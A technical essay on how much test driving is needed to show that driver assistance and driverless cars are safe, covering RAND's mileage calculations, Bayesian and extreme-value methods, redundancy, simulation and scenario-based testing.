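A common objection to relying on supervision is that drivers pay less attention as systems improve. Suppose engineers reduce the errors in the example from one per 10,000 km to one per 100,000 km. A driver who covers 15,000 km a year then experiences an error every six or seven years instead of every eight months. If this driver still corrects 99.9 percent of errors, the car crashes once per 100 million km. If the driver corrects only 99 percent, the crash rate is the same as before the improvement. At 95 percent, the car crashes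 once every 2 million km, five times as often as before the improvement.

Zhao and colleagues think better automation most likely weakens supervision, because it affects how much drivers trust the system and how aware they are of their surroundings. Jackson and colleagues cite "vigilance decrement", the loss of attention during long periods of monitoring, as a reason why handing control back to a human is problematic. Neither group measured the size of the effect in cars. Their papers support the objection that better automation weakens supervision, but not the claim that better assistance systems are more dangerous overall.

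For that claim to hold, the share of errors that drivers miss must grow by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. This is plausible if drivers miss only one error in a thousand at first, since a slight loss of attention could raise that share tenfold, but it is impossible if they already miss one in ten and errors become more than ten times rarer. The objection therefore applies most to systems whose safety depends most on the driver. It applies less to AEB, because the driver still steers and controls the speed, and a function that almost never acts gives them little opportunity to stop paying attention.

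Manufacturers can't carry a controllability factor over from one version to the next, even if the new version makes fewer errors. They need to measure how drivers behave once they are used to the improved system. Such a study is still far smaller than the test drive needed to show directly that the death rate is tolerable.

### The RAND calculation for driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far fully automated cars would have to drive to show they are safe from counts of crashes, injuries and deaths alone. They compared the cars with human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. To convert distances into time, they assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which covers 21.9 million miles a year.

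They began with the most favourable case, a car that has no failures during the test. Their formula treats each mile as a separate trial:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

C is the confidence level and R is the probability of completing a mile without a death. For rates this low, the result is practically the same as in the zero-event test. To show with 95 percent confidence that the death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death, which would take the fleet 12.5 years.

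Like every zero-event test, this one often fails cars that are good enough. A driverless car with a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers would have only a 9 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive for engineers to estimate their death rate to within 20 percent at 95 percent confidence. Engineers would need to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

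The remaining calculation comes closest to the public's question of whether the cars are safer than human drivers. If the cars really have 20 percent fewer deaths per mile, about 5 billion miles would give an even chance of showing a statistically significant difference. An 80 percent chance would require about 11 billion miles, which would take the fleet around 500 years. The required distance grows as the difference shrinks, so with only 5 percent fewer deaths it rises to 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving by the fleet.

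The death rate has changed little since then. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) projects 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, a figure the agency will still revise slightly. The table shows the three calculations repeated with that rate, next to RAND's original results, with all distances in millions of miles.

| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths, 2013 rate | Deaths, 2025 rate | Reported injuries, 2013 | Reported crashes, 2013 |
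|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events in the test | 275 | 272 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8,800 | 8,700 | 125 | 51 |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11,300 | 11,200 | 161 | 65 |

The death rate was similar in 2013 and 2025 but changed greatly in between. NHTSA's figures rose to 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021, which would have reduced the event-free distance to 217 million miles. Potter reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026 in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, but the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than over the whole year. Rates also differ between states, so a company needs a longer test where human drivers are safer. With the 2025 estimates, showing that a system matches human drivers would take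 188 million miles in New Mexico, where the rate is 1.59, and 526 million in Massachusetts, where it is 0.57.

Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, and they note that this makes their distances too short. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, which also changes as cars become safer. One crash can kill several people, so deaths aren't independent, and this adds uncertainty to the longer calculations. However, a regulator might accept cars that are at most slightly worse than human drivers. If the cars are in fact better, a test of that weaker claim could be shorter.

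The software would also have to stay the same throughout the test, and no company would leave it unchanged for 12.5 years, let alone 400. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't demonstrate safety through test drives alone, at least where deaths and injuries are concerned, and need other methods as well.

### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Crashes are much more common than deaths, so testing the crash rate instead of the death rate seems to require far fewer miles. Peter Bishop of the consultancy Adelard suggested this in a mailing-list post soon after the RAND study appeared. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) argues that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, so whatever stops a crash from becoming fatal today will continue to do so. He read off RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, or one year for 100 cars driving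 10,000 miles each, though RAND's table gives 1.6 million.

This distance is practical, but it is enough only if the fleet has no crashes during the test. Google's test fleet had 11 crashes in its first 1.3 million miles, according to Kalra and Paddock, of which seven were too minor for an official report. Because of the other four, the fleet would already have failed the test, whoever was at fault. To show a 20 percent improvement over the human crash rate with reasonable reliability, the fleet would need to drive 65 million miles, which would take three years.

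Bishop's argument also assumes that the severity factor is the same for driverless cars as for human drivers. The 2013 figures show about 174 reported crashes for every death. If a driverless car crashes half as often, but each crash is three times as likely to kill someone, it causes 50 percent more deaths while appearing twice as safe. This could happen if the software avoids the many small collisions caused by inattention but occasionally fails to detect an obstacle at full speed. Seat belts and airbags reduce the harm from a given impact, but they don't affect the car's speed when it hits something. A manufacturer therefore needs separate evidence about severity to draw conclusions about deaths from crash counts.

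### Driverless cars on motorways

RAND's distances apply to cars that can drive anywhere a human can. A system limited to motorways has fewer situations to deal with, but it has to match a lower human death rate. Wachenfeld and Winner (2016), in *The Release of Autonomous Vehicles*, estimated that a motorway system in Germany would need 6.62 billion km of test driving. They started from an average of 662 million km between fatal accidents on German motorways and assumed the system was twice as safe as human drivers, which would give it about an even chance of passing the test.

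The factor of ten between those two distances follows from the Poisson model. Over 6.62 billion km, a system at the human rate would have ten fatal accidents on average, and a system twice as safe would have five. If the test allows at most four, the first system passes 3 percent of the time and the second 44 percent. If it allowed five, the safer system would pass more often, but the system at the human rate would pass more than 5 percent of the time. The zero-event test would take only about 2 billion km, but a system twice as safe would usually fail it.

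Limiting a driverless system to easier roads therefore doesn't shorten this kind of test. It can make the system easier to build and the list of situations more manageable, but neither advantage affects a calculation that includes only distance and fatal accidents.

### The same limit in software

Computer scientists had reached a similar conclusion about software long before. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, both published in 1993, argue that testing can't demonstrate the extremely low failure rates required of the most critical software.

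A common target for critical functions in aircraft is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Under the Poisson model, engineers would need 3 billion hours of operation without a failure to show this with 95 percent confidence, unless they have other evidence that the software is reliable. A thousand copies running day and night would take 342 years to accumulate those hours.

One possible source of such evidence is the decline in failures as engineers find and repair faults, which they can extrapolate with a reliability growth model. Butler and Finelli found that these models still require excessive testing. Zhao and colleagues applied eight of them to Waymo's disengagements and consider them useful for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe enough. The latest software change may have greatly increased the failure rate, and the model's estimate wouldn't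 reflect this until the next failure.

Engineers can also build two channels that must both fail before anything dangerous happens. If each fails once in 32,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together only about once in a billion hours, and each channel can be tested in a practical amount of time. But engineers can't confirm by testing that the failures are independent to this degree, because they would have to observe how often both channels fail together, which is the rare event they wanted to avoid testing for.

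Littlewood and Strigini also considered good engineering practice and combinations of different kinds of evidence. Combined evidence can support a stronger claim than testing alone, but they thought it could not support one as strong as the most critical systems need. This premise is the most open to dispute, because it depends on what other methods can achieve, which could change as they improve. The conclusion is also only about proof, so a system may well be as safe as required even though nobody can demonstrate it.

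Cars have a less demanding target than aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.6 million hours, roughly 275 times the aircraft rate of one event in a billion hours. Driverless cars have to meet this target on their own, so the required test distance is still out of reach before release. An assistance system avoids this problem because a driver supervises it. If drivers correct 99.9 percent of its errors, it can make a thousand times as many errors as a driverless system for the same number of crashes, and engineers can test for a rate that high.

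### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao and colleagues studied how much a manufacturer could reduce road testing by including what it already knows about the car. They agree with RAND that road testing alone is inadequate, but object that the RAND calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the car's design. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would require a complete prior distribution, which few engineers could justify. The result also depends heavily on that prior when the test produces no deaths or only one.

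In Zhao and colleagues' example of conservative Bayesian inference, a manufacturer aims to build a car a hundred times safer than human drivers and is 90 percent confident that it has succeeded. It also accepts that no car can average fewer than one death per 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. Many prior distributions fit both statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

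When the test produces no deaths, the least favourable prior has only two possible death rates. With 90 percent probability the car only just meets the manufacturer's goal, and with 10 percent probability it is very slightly more dangerous than human drivers, which is the hardest kind of bad car to detect. For low rates, the distance then simplifies to:

n = ln[ c/(1 − c) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

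Here c is the confidence required after the test, θ is the confidence before it, p is the human death rate and ε is the manufacturer's goal. If the manufacturer is 90 percent confident at the start that the car meets the goal, the odds are 9 to 1. Reaching 95 percent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, means raising them by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If the manufacturer is only 10 percent confident at the start, the odds have to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. RAND's figure of 275 million miles lies between these two results.

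At 50 percent prior confidence, the formula gives 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's result. At 95 percent, it gives zero, since the manufacturer already has the confidence it needs. The large reduction in required miles in the favourable case therefore comes from the prior belief. A manufacturer that claims it needs only 69 million miles has to justify 90 percent confidence that its car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, a far stronger claim than the one it wants to prove.

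By the same method, a single death would raise the total distance that a manufacturer with 90 percent prior confidence needs to show that its car is as safe as human drivers from 69 million miles to 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because the method uses the worst prior. After a death, the least favourable assumption is that the good version of the car is practically perfect, with one death per 10¹⁵ miles. A death is almost impossible in such a car, so it is strong evidence that the manufacturer has built the bad version, and only a very long distance without another death can outweigh that evidence.

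This makes the required distance depend on the lowest death rate assumed to be technically possible. In an example from Zhao and colleagues with one death and a stricter target of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, their method requires 3.88 billion miles if that limit is one death per 10¹⁵ miles, and 2.2 billion if it is one per 10¹². Both limits are far below any rate that engineers could observe, so neither matters in practice for road safety, yet the choice between them changes the required distance by more than a billion miles. With the flat prior described earlier, the same example requires 1.15 billion miles.

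The gap widens with more deaths. To show at most 8.72 deaths per billion miles after 43 deaths, conservative inference requires 78.9 billion miles and the flat prior 6.4 billion. Zhao and colleagues also compare these figures with RAND's 5 billion miles, but that comparison is unfair to their own method because RAND's distance is only enough to show that a car with 8.72 deaths per billion miles is better than human drivers, at 10.9. Showing that the car's true rate is below 8.72 is harder.

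A manufacturer might respond to a first death by blaming bad luck and asking permission to continue testing. In the example with 69 million miles, it would have to drive about 1.5 billion more miles without a death to restore its earlier claim. Zhao and colleagues accept that their method can require far more driving than others after a death, and consider this in the interest of public safety.

They suggest justifying a high prior confidence with a separate safety function that doesn't rely on machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Because its task is simple, engineers may be able to verify it by conventional methods. They say that no one has yet solved the problem of supporting prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people now expect of driverless cars. In a later mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers finds this approach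 more realistic than RAND's calculation, since nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that give some confidence before it drives. But he writes that strong claims "remain hard to prove".

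## Methods that aim to replace test kilometres

Even for an assistance system, a field test can require millions of kilometres, and one unneeded braking event may force the manufacturer to start again. Sequential and Bayesian tests change how engineers evaluate a drive. Other methods change what engineers count, or let them gather some of the evidence outside road tests. These methods save kilometres because engineers assume something that a longer drive would have shown directly, so the reliability of the result depends on how sound that assumption is.

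### Counting a more frequent event

Hazardous behaviour is often the last step in a chain of events, and the earlier steps can be far more common. For example, an AEB system normally brakes unnecessarily only after its software has wrongly predicted a collision. Most of these false predictions disappear before the system brakes, such as when the other car turns away.

Engineers can therefore split the rate of unneeded braking into two factors:

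rate of unneeded braking = rate of false predictions × P(braking | false prediction)

Betschinske and colleagues trace this kind of split to Vaicenavicius and colleagues, whose method ISO 21448 adopted in an annex. In the standard's example of collisions after a late or missed detection, the frequent event is the presence of an object, because a car can only fail to detect something that exists. Engineers can estimate the two factors by different methods. If the estimates have error probabilities α₁ and α₂, the confidence in the product is at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂), because the product can be too low only if at least one estimate is too low.

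This method could greatly reduce the distance driven in new tests. An example is a system that makes one false prediction per 1,000 km and has to meet the earlier limit of one unneeded braking event per million km. The engineers feed recordings of older drives into the new software until it has made 10,000 false predictions, and none of them leads to braking. This shows with 97.5 percent confidence that fewer than one in 2,700 false predictions leads to braking. The system then meets the limit if it makes no more than one false prediction per 370 km, and a test drive of 10,000 km is nearly always enough to show this, also at 97.5 percent confidence. The overall confidence is 95 percent, for which the zero-event test needs 3.0 million km.

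But the recordings in this example cover about ten million km, so the manufacturer has reused driving from earlier projects rather than avoided it. Without the recordings, the engineers would have to learn from the test drive itself how often a false prediction leads to braking. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 does, they need about 3,700 false predictions without braking, and the car has to drive 3.7 million km to produce them, which is more than in the original test. Betschinske and colleagues similarly found in simulations that estimating this factor from field-test data still required additional samples.

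The method therefore assumes that false predictions in the old recordings resemble those the new car will make. If the old cars drove mostly on motorways, or carried a different radar, the share of false predictions that leads to braking could be quite different. Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to correct for this, and consider the missing step to be a proof that the two sets of data are equivalent. Engineers can still use the false predictions to find where the software misreads traffic.

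### Redundant channels

Some cars can detect an obstacle with either a camera or a radar. If the car stays safe as long as one of the two works, engineers can set a separate target for each and calculate the failure rate of the pair.

Suppose each of two channels fails in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Engineers can show with 95 percent confidence that a single channel fails no more than once in 10,000 hours by testing it for about 30,000 hours without a failure, and they can test both channels on the same drive. Testing the pair directly would take 300 million hours.

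If just 1 percent of each channel's failures also affect the other, the pair fails about once in a million hours, or a hundred times as often as calculated. The pair is still a hundred times as reliable as one channel, but the 30,000-hour test has only a 3 percent chance of including a shared failure. To show that shared failures occur less than once in 100 million hours, engineers would need 300 million hours without one, as many as the direct test requires.

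Butler and Finelli write the probability that channels A and B fail together as:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)]

If the failures are independent, the bracketed term is zero, but engineers can't check this without measuring P(A and B) itself. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails if two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, the probability of a system failure in any given hour is 3 in 10 billion. If coincident failures instead occur once in 10 million hours, the system is more than 300 times as likely to fail. A test lasting 100 years would still most likely contain no such failure.

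Butler and Finelli reject the idea of measuring the dependence between less reliable programs, whose joint failures are common enough to observe, and applying the result to better ones. They argue that nobody could check that the relationship still holds when failures are extremely rare, because this would need a large sample of redundant systems, each tested for over 100,000 years. Poddey and colleagues rely on this argument when they object to shorter test distances for cars that combine data from several sensors. They think showing even a certain level of independence is a bigger problem than driving the original distance.

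Experimental evidence also weighs against assuming independence, at least for software. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A camera and a radar use different physical principles, so they may have less in common than programs written to one specification. They can still fail together in heavy snow, or because the same software combines their data.

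Engineers can include dependence in the calculation. Betschinske and colleagues cite work by Berk and colleagues on vehicle sensors that uses a beta-binomial model. For two sensors that each fail with probability p, and whose failures have a correlation of ρ, it gives:

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If p is one in 10,000 and ρ is 0.01, the result is again about one in a million. The formula makes the assumption explicit, but engineers still have to find and justify a value for ρ.

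Redundancy also protects against only some errors. If a car brakes only when its camera and radar agree, both must be wrong at the same time for it to brake unnecessarily, but a missed detection by either one is enough to prevent necessary braking. If each sensor independently misses one obstacle in 100, the car fails to brake for almost two in 100. Betschinske and colleagues expect the method to work mostly for parts of a system, because a second, fully independent channel for all of AEB is usually neither economical nor desirable.

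### Extrapolating from near misses

A long test drive without a collision still contains many near-collisions. Engineers can use these to estimate the risk of a collision with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate rare floods from ordinary flood records.

They first choose a measure that rises as a collision gets closer, and a threshold above which they count a near miss. Then they fit a curve to the values above the threshold and extend it to the value at which a collision occurs. For high thresholds, the theory suggests a generalised Pareto distribution:

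P(exceeding the threshold by more than y | near miss) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far near misses typically exceed the threshold. The shape ξ describes how quickly larger values become rarer. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and if ξ is negative, there is a highest possible value.

The extrapolation is very sensitive to the shape parameter. The table assumes one near miss per 500 km and a collision at ten scale units above the threshold.

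| Shape ξ | Probability that a near miss is a collision | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.004 | 120,000 km |
| 0 | 0.00005 | 11 million km |
| −0.05 | 0.000001 | 520 million km |

At a shape of −0.1, the highest possible value is ten scale units, so the model predicts that collisions never happen. A test drive of 250,000 km would provide 500 near misses, and the standard error of the shape would be roughly 0.045. Engineers could not reliably tell a shape of 0 from one of −0.05 with that much data, although their predicted collision rates differ by a factor of nearly 50.

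The method has nevertheless produced reasonable estimates of rear-end collision frequency when compared with an estimate from crash statistics. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson applied it to a field test of 250,000 km in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, and their results suggest that data without any collisions can predict how often collisions happen. The comparison required a known crash rate, however, and there may be no such rate for a new system's errors until many customers have driven with the system.

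Time to collision indicates no danger when two cars drive 10 metres apart at the same speed on a motorway, because they are not on course to collide, even though the second driver could hardly react if the first braked hard. Åsljung and Fredriksson, in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, found that the choice of measure significantly affects the conclusions, and that with the right one engineers need less data than with established statistical methods. Betschinske and colleagues agree that the approach is promising, but found no criteria in the literature for choosing the most suitable measure.

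Engineers also have to choose the threshold. If it is too low, the data include a lot of ordinary driving, to which the Pareto formula doesn't apply, and if it is too high, too few near misses remain. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) chooses the threshold with an optimisation that weighs several criteria, using field data from Volvo cars. Its measure is the Brake Threat Number, which is the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the maximum braking the car can achieve. At a value of 1, full braking only just avoids the collision.

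To estimate false activations, engineers need to know how close the system came to braking unnecessarily, rather than how close the car came to a crash. *A Novel Approach for the Safety Validation of Emergency Intervention Functions* (Schrimpf, Betschinske and Peters, 2024) proposes a measure for systems that decide by moving between defined states, such as monitoring and braking. The measure indicates how near the system is to intervening at every moment of the drive. Engineers then review the moments when the system came close and judge whether an intervention would have been hazardous. Extreme value theory is meant to be used to estimate a rate for longer distances from these cases. Schrimpf and colleagues mainly derive and demonstrate the measure, and leave validation of the whole approach to later work.

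The approach assumes that actual false activations come from the same process as the near ones. This is plausible when a system slightly misjudges the path of another car, because small errors are common and large ones are rare. It is less plausible when a metal plate in the road looks like a stopped car. The system might go from normal driving to full braking at the first such plate, with no sign of the problem in the earlier data.

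A more modest use of near misses is to monitor cars already on the road. In *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Åsljung compared a monitor based on near misses with one based on actual events. In a fictional development project, the near-miss monitor significantly reduced exposure to risk from releasing an unsafe function. Such a monitor can be useful even if the estimated collision rate is somewhat wrong, whereas a decision to release the car depends on that rate.

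### Oversampling dangerous situations

Most simulated driving is as uneventful as real driving, so computers can spend a long time on situations in which nothing could go wrong. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test and then corrects the result. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test, each crash counts as:

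weight = p(x) / q(x)

In a hypothetical example, one in 10,000 encounters with another car is a dangerous cut-in, and the system crashes in one out of 100 dangerous cut-ins and in no other encounter. The crash rate is one per million encounters, so a simulation of normal traffic needs 100 million encounters to produce 100 crashes. If engineers make half of the simulated encounters dangerous cut-ins, they need only 20,000. They then weight each crash by the share of dangerous cut-ins in normal traffic divided by their share in the simulation, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The 100 crashes together count as 0.02 of a crash in 20,000 encounters, which is again one per million.

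This estimate is unbiased only relative to the traffic model p. If dangerous cut-ins really occur in one out of 2,000 encounters, the true crash rate is five times as high, and running more simulations makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Engineers also have to sample, at least occasionally, every situation in which a crash is possible, because the estimate omits crashes in any situation x for which q(x) is zero.

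Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, present the latest form of a method that applies importance sampling to whole traffic environments. They first build a naturalistic driving environment, a simulation in which the other road users behave as recorded human drivers do. They use x for the initial positions and speeds of all vehicles together with every later action of the other road users. The crash rate is the average crash probability over the distribution of x. They then make the other road users behave dangerously more often and use importance sampling to remove the resulting bias. The tester doesn't need to know how the automated car works internally.

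An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), reports tests of the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in simulated city traffic and normal weather. The researchers estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times their figure for an average human driver. The tests also revealed faults the researchers had not been looking for. For example, the car stopped unexpectedly because it could not get through certain roundabouts, which the developers fixed after the researchers reported it.

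These results show that the method can find a bad system, but they hardly test its main advantage. At one crash per 330 miles, an ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in 33,000 miles. A system about as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles to produce as many, which makes importance sampling necessary. For such a system, the simulated crash rate depends much more on how accurately the model represents rare behaviour.

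The estimate is also meant to cover only behavioural safety, which Liu and colleagues define as how well a car reacts to and interacts with traffic when the system is "functionally sufficient and free of errors". This definition excludes errors such as ghost objects in the radar data, which can make AEB brake unnecessarily.

Some methods also steer a simulation towards dangerous situations but leave out the correction. In *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020) trained a simulated pedestrian to cross the road so that an approaching car came closer than a set safe distance. The pedestrian could move at up to 10 m/s, roughly the speed of a sprinter. The researchers divided the number of successful scenarios by the total. This method finds weaknesses efficiently, but the percentage depends on how well the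 pedestrian has learned to create dangerous situations and does not measure how often the car would fail on real roads.

On real roads, engineers can oversample by choosing difficult routes. The Darmstadt AEB braked unnecessarily about 65 times as often at urban intersections as on average across all the recordings, so test cars that drove mainly there would record errors much faster. Betschinske and colleagues found proposals for planning such routes, but none that calculated how many kilometres this would save. A route has many features that might affect the system, and engineers would need a lot of field data to estimate how common each combination is. They could also mistake a correlation for a cause. If cars brake unnecessarily more often on one route because it rained on the test days, the correction for that route will be wrong. Engineers can, however, safely leave out driving in which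 the system is guaranteed to be inactive.

### Testing scenario by scenario

In scenario-based testing, engineers divide driving into typical situations and test each one separately. They may begin with a description in words, such as "another car cuts in", then add parameters, such as speed and distance, and choose the values for each test. They can run these tests in simulation or on a track.

De Gelder and colleagues, whose work Betschinske and colleagues review, turn such tests into a rate in four steps. They list the scenarios in the operational design domain, estimate how often each occurs per hour of driving, simulate the system's response, and calculate the expected number of undesired events:

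events per hour = sum over all scenarios of (occurrences per hour × P(event | scenario))

A hypothetical motorway system meets three cut-ins an hour and crashes in one out of 10 million of them. It also meets a sharply braking car every two hours and crashes in one out of 5 million such cases. Together, the two scenarios lead to one crash in 2.5 million hours. If the engineers forgot about objects lying in the road, which the car meets once in 1,000 hours and hits in one case out of 100, they would miss a crash every 100,000 hours, 25 times the rate of the other two scenarios combined. The result therefore depends on a complete list of scenarios, and de Gelder and colleagues conclude that finding all the relevant categories needs more research.

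Coverage measures are meant to show how complete the list is. Hauer and colleagues calculate the probability that a scenario type of a given frequency has not yet appeared in a set of driving data. For instance, if a type occurs in one out of 1,000 trips, the chance that 3,000 independent trips don't include it is 5 percent. De Gelder and colleagues measure how completely a data set covers the activities that make up scenarios and, in later work, how well a collection of scenarios covers a design domain and the data.

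Betschinske and colleagues found no publication that specifies how much coverage is enough. More data may not increase coverage if the cars collect it in the wrong way. For example, a fleet that drives only in summer won't record a snow-covered junction, however far it goes.

Even with a complete list of scenarios, engineers must still choose which parameter values to test. At 20 values per parameter, testing every combination takes 400 tests for a cut-in with two parameters and 64 million for one with six. Engineers can test fewer values if they assume that the system behaves similarly between them, for example that a car that brakes in time at 40 and 50 km/h also does so at 45. Betschinske and colleagues cite evidence that this assumption does not hold in general, and a survey that found no method to ensure that it holds.

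The scenario test that Liu and colleagues used for Autoware shows how much engineers have to simplify. They chose 14 scenarios that represent 71.5 percent of crashes in their urban design domain. For the cut-in, they analysed 11,701 real examples but varied only the relative speed and the distance, while the other car changed lanes along a fixed curve at constant speed. They rated each case's difficulty by how hard the automated car would have to brake compared with human drivers, and tested difficult cases more densely. The software had to avoid a collision in three runs of every case. The main text reports that it passed eight of the 14 scenarios, but the abstract reports six.

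A list of passed scenarios can't be converted directly into test kilometres. One proposal estimates how many scenarios a given mileage contains. If an average scenario covers 500 metres, 3.0 million km contain 6 million scenarios, from which engineers can subtract those that overlap or repeat. This gives the number of tests to run but doesn't identify them. Betschinske and colleagues note that nobody has yet proved in practice that scenario-based testing reduces the overall effort, although researchers widely consider it more efficient than distance-based testing.

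### Simulation and recorded drives

Manufacturers commonly test new software by replaying recorded drives instead of repeating them. If engineers change the software four times after a drive of 3.0 million km, they would have to cover another 12 million km to repeat the drive for each new version. Replay lets them reuse the original recordings, provided they have validated the replay and changed only the software.

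Replay suits AEB because the system doesn't affect the car's movement until it brakes. The recording therefore remains realistic up to the first intervention, which is the event engineers want to count. A new version of adaptive cruise control, however, would soon leave a different gap from the recorded one, so the rest of the recording would no longer show what the system would have encountered.

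Engineers also weaken the evidence if they use the same recordings to improve the software and to test it. Once they have corrected every unneeded braking event in the recordings, a replay without such events is expected, and the zero-event formula no longer gives 95 percent confidence for new roads. For the test, they need recordings they did not use during development.

New sensors weaken replay further, because a recording contains only what the old sensors measured. A higher-resolution radar might separate two objects that the old one merged, but it might also pick up reflections that the old one missed. Betschinske and colleagues add that mounting position and vehicle vibration can also affect the measurements, and conclude that a hardware change still requires a full field test. The supplier ZF claimed in a 2021 press release that it could convert existing recordings into the data a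 new sensor would have produced. Betschinske and colleagues found no public details of how this works and no method in the scientific literature for checking such a conversion. Recordings also become less relevant with age, as the earlier example of rental scooters shows.

A complete simulation needs no recordings from the new car, but it requires accurate models of the sensors, the surroundings and the vehicle. If half of a system's unneeded braking comes from causes that the simulation doesn't include, the simulated rate will be half the true rate, however many kilometres are simulated. Some engineers add virtual objects or events to real recordings, but small errors in the models can still greatly affect the results.

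Poddey and colleagues consider a full simulation of an open context intractable. They value simulation for studying particular sensor weaknesses and what would happen in a specific situation. In their view, only observing real traffic can reveal problems caused by something missing from the engineers' model. Test tracks avoid some modelling problems because the car and its sensors are real, but engineers cannot reproduce the weather there at will.

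### How the approaches compare

In their review, Betschinske and colleagues rated each approach on four criteria: whether engineers can calculate its effect on the test distance, how well it protects the validity of the result, whether it is ready for use, and whether it works without knowledge of the system's internal structure. The last criterion matters especially to outside testers, who may have access to the car but not to its software. The table gives their ratings in words for the approaches discussed here. Importance sampling has no row because they treat it as a possible basis for selecting test routes and as a tool in scenario-based testing.

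| Approach | Effect can be calculated | Validity | Ready for use | Works without internal knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a more frequent event | good | medium to good | medium to good | poor to good |
| Redundant channels | good | medium | good | poor |
| Selecting test routes | poor to good | poor | poor | medium to good |
| Extrapolating from near misses | good | poor to good | medium | poor to good |
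| Replay with converted recordings | good | medium | poor | poor |
| Scenario-based testing | medium to good | medium | medium | poor to good |

Betschinske and colleagues stress that the ratings are their own subjective judgement, and some are open to question. They rate redundancy as ready for use because the statistical models exist, but Butler and Finelli object that engineers can't obtain the evidence of independence those models need. A wide range, such as "poor to good", usually means that the rating depends on details like the chosen near-miss measure.

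Betschinske and colleagues think it is particularly important to develop the two approaches that study what happens before an error, namely counting a more frequent event and extrapolating from near misses. These approaches also help engineers understand the system, which is a good reason to prefer them. However, the recommendation is not independent, because members of the same group had proposed versions of both for emergency braking in 2024.

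Manufacturers could combine several approaches, for example by replaying recordings from difficult routes and counting false collision predictions. This could reduce test driving more than any one method, but the result would be valid only if every method's assumptions held. Betschinske and colleagues found hardly any detailed examples of how to apply such methods to a real system, apart from a few distance calculations.

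They conclude that no method, including scenario-based testing, can yet fully replace the field test. Even if scenario-based testing overcomes its present problems, they expect engineers to still need field tests to some extent, because the published methods use data from real driving to check whether the scenarios cover enough of it.

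## Whether test drives can represent an open environment

All these methods, and the calculations so far, assume that test drives give a fair picture of later use. Poddey and colleagues dispute this assumption for complex systems in an open context. Their paper is a conceptual analysis without driving data, so the strength of its conclusion depends on its premises.

### Purpose, context and realisation

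Poddey and colleagues describe a system by three linked aspects. The purpose is what the system is for, such as driving by itself on a motorway. The context is where and under what conditions it must do this. The realisation is what engineers build, including the sensors, software and brakes. The same three aspects apply to each component. A radar, for example, also has a purpose and a context within the car.

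They argue that nobody can completely describe the purpose, the context or the realisation. The purpose rests partly on expectations that people never state. A specification may require the car to keep a safe distance, and most people could judge whether it did so in a particular scene, but they could not go through every scene in advance. What the engineers wrote can therefore differ from what they meant. The context is open, so no description of it is complete. The realisation has a finite design, but its behaviour emerges from how its parts interact. For example, a distance controller and a brake controller that each work well alone might together make the car surge and brake behind a hesitant driver.

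Each aspect also depends on the other two. In their example of a car with radar, metal structures beside the road matter but heat radiation may not. If the manufacturer then adds an infrared camera to find pedestrians at night, sun-warmed walls and hot exhausts become relevant, even though the road hasn't changed. A test drive that included everything relevant to the old car may therefore miss something relevant to the new one.

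### The argument in steps

Poddey and colleagues develop their case over several sections of the paper. In short form, it is:

1. Engineers can infer the error rate in use from a test only if the test is representative, meaning that it matches use in the features that affect the system.
2. To judge whether a test is representative, they have to know which features those are.
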